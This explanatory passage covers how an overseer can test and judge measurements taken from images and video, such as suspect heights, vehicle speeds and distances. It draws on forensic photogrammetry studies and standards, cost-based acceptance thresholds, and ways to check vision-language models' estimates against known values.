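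A suspect who is 181 cm tall fits this result, but so do many other people. If men in the area average 181 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, the measurement is only about four times as likely if the suspect is the perpetrator as if a random man is. For a perpetrator and suspect who are both 195 cm tall, the ratio is about 30. Alberink and colleagues use this kind of ratio to express how strong the evidence from a match is.

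The test persons can only imitate the perpetrator's pose, so some of the error remains unknown. Fryer, a photogrammetrist who presented height measurements in court, placed an assistant of similar height in the robber's stance and measured him. This suggested adding 3 to 5 cm to the height measured from the image. Criminisi, Reid and Zisserman calculated a total uncertainty of about that size for the man filmed by a security camera, but they did not account for posture.

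Tests can also show that a method has failed. Edelman, Alberink and Hoogeboom (2010), in *Comparison of the Performance of Two Methods for Height Estimation*, compared heights measured using vanishing points with heights measured in a three-dimensional model of the crime scene. Both methods were accurate for people of known height when the camera settings were unchanged. When the camera had been moved since the crime, the examiners had to find new vanishing points for the test images. The model still gave accurate heights, but the vanishing points gave wrong ones, probably because the straight lines in the picture were hard to make out. The formula was the same both times, so an overseer who checked only the mathematics would have missed the problem.

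Westlake and Epstein (2019), in *Determination of Vehicle Speed from Recorded Video Using Reverse Projection Photogrammetry*, used the frame timing in a video's metadata to estimate speeds in a fatal crash. Their estimates differed from the speeds in one vehicle's event data recorder by an average of 1.4 mph. That is a good result, but it comes from a single crash.

*Speed Analysis from Video* (2021) used an instrumented car and three cameras to test the effect of timing. The frame rate was constant on one camera, varied slightly on another and varied more on the third. The speeds calculated from the camera with the constant frame rate closely matched those measured by the car's instruments.

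*ForeSpeed* (2025) is a collection of surveillance videos made with different camera settings, because few studies had tested speed estimation under the uncontrolled conditions of real investigations. *Validation of SynthEyes for Use in Collision Reconstruction* (2025) deals with dashcam video. Timing a car between two landmarks gives only its average speed, which can hide braking, but calculating its position in every frame can introduce other errors.

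We can't infer a VLM's accuracy from that of trained examiners using specialised software, but an overseer can test a VLM in the same way. Someone drives past the camera ten times at recorded speeds, and the VLM estimates each speed from the video without knowing the recorded one. The overseer can then compare the true and estimated speeds without seeing any of the videos.

### Reporting the error

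SWGDE's *Best Practices for the Forensic Use of Photogrammetry* (version 1.2, 2022), guidance from a US working group on digital evidence, recommends that examiners estimate both imprecision and bias, or state the method's limitations in the report if they can't. In its example, a bank robber measures 6 feet 1 inch from the floor to the top of his headwear in one image. The examiner should note the effects of image resolution, the robber's position, his shoes and headwear, and where he was in his stride. To avoid bias, the examiner shouldn't know the suspects' heights.

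OSAC's *Standard Guide for Forensic Photogrammetry* (2023), from a US body that develops forensic standards, adds that examiners should put the measuring device in several positions at the scene. Reviewers shouldn't know the examiner's conclusions, for the same reason that a second observer shouldn't know the claimed pixel values. ASTM International's guide of the same name (2026) covers the same three phases of evidence preparation, methodology and interpretation.

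The British regulator issued its warning about speeds from video after forensic units got unsatisfactory results in proficiency tests. Organisers sometimes design these tests to be difficult, so the results don't directly show how often real cases go wrong. In August 2024, no organisation had the accreditation required for this work, and some had paused the work. In 2026, UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was still setting up a project to develop the accreditation.

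According to the Forensic Science Regulator, a speed reported without a range, or with a very narrow one, may mean that nobody estimated the uncertainty. A standard range applied to every case is also a bad sign, because scenes and cameras differ.

An overseer can check whether a narrow range is plausible. An example report from the police's Forensic Capability Network gives an average speed of 64 ± 0.65 mph over about 51.8 m. At that speed the car covers the distance in 1.81 s, and the range is ±1% of the speed. If the video has 25 frames per second, a timing error of one frame is 2.2% of that time. The range could still be right if the examiner had precise timestamps, but the overseer should ask for them.

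### Choosing what to do with the number

Whether an error of 4.4 km/h matters depends on what someone wants to do with the speed. The overseer can decide in three steps:

1. Write down the use of the number and the precision it requires, preferably before seeing the number.
2. Compare this with the error, including the chance that an assumption is wrong.
3. Accept the number, accept it as a range, ask for another anchor or reading, or record the quantity as undetermined.

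The same 54 ± 4.4 km/h can lead to any of these decisions:

| Use of the speed | What it requires | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether the car was doing roughly 50 or 80 km/h | An error below 15 km/h | Accept 54 km/h |
| Estimate the braking distance at 6.7 m/s² | A lower and an upper value | Accept 49.6 to 58.4 km/h, which gives 14 to 20 m |
| Decide whether the driver exceeded 50 km/h | 99% confidence | Ask for another anchor or reading |
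| Decide the same when the video could be 25 or 30 frames per second and nobody can find out | The correct frame rate | Record as undetermined |

When asking for more evidence, the overseer should start with the largest error, which here is timing. Exact timestamps would remove that 2.8% error and narrow the interval to ±3.3 km/h, while measuring the car's movement perfectly would only narrow it to ±4.3 km/h. With exact timestamps and the manufacturer's wheelbase for the car's exact model version, the result would be 54 ± 2.6 km/h and the probability of speeding would be about 99.9%.

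The required confidence follows from the costs of being wrong. Let $A$ be the cost of accepting a false claim, $R$ the cost of refusing a true one, and $p$ the probability that the claim is true. Accepting has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)A < pR$, which means

$$p > \frac{A}{A+R}$$

If a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false refusal, the overseer should accept a claim only when it is more than 95% likely to be true. The claim that the car was speeding passes at 96%, but allowing for a 10% chance that the car model is wrong lowers this to 93%, and the claim fails. A small doubt about an assumption can therefore affect the decision more than a better pixel reading.

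This is also why a single cutoff for all purposes, such as SceneRuler's limit of a quarter of the value, will be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others.

### The cost of refusing

An overseer who refuses most numbers will rarely accept a wrong one, but will also reject many that are good enough. For example, an overseer who accepted SceneRuler's answers only when the system marked the quantity as determined would have refused 70% of them, although the refused answers had an average MRA only about 0.1 lower than the accepted ones.

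Frequent refusals may also lead people to ask the claimant directly and get the number without an error range. A blind person looking for a bench can do more with "about 5 m ahead, possibly 4 to 7" than with "undetermined".

Some numbers are probably right even though nobody can derive them. In the test by He and colleagues, the system calculated a value for 100 of the 111 undetermined quantities without confirming that it was correct. The VLM gave that value in 35 answers, which had an average MRA of 0.669. In the other 65 it gave its own number, with an average MRA of 0.677. The VLM's own numbers, which had no derivation, were therefore about as accurate as the calculated values it used, which came from an inadequate reconstruction.

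An overseer can pass on such a number as an estimate, with an error taken from the claimant's record on similar questions. In the study by Liu and colleagues, about 70% of Claude Opus 5.5's estimates of indoor distances were within 25% of the true value. If the same model estimates an indoor distance as 4 m, the overseer can be roughly 70% confident that the true distance is between 3.2 and 5.3 m, provided the scene resembles those in the study.

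The estimate is good enough for low-stakes decisions and for choosing what to measure properly. It can also reveal a gross error, such as a derived width that is ten times too large. A guess of 65 cm for the sign's width is enough to decide whether the sign fits in a van, but not to order a frame for it. If someone later uses the sign as the reference object for a window, the window's width is also only an estimate and has to be recorded as one.
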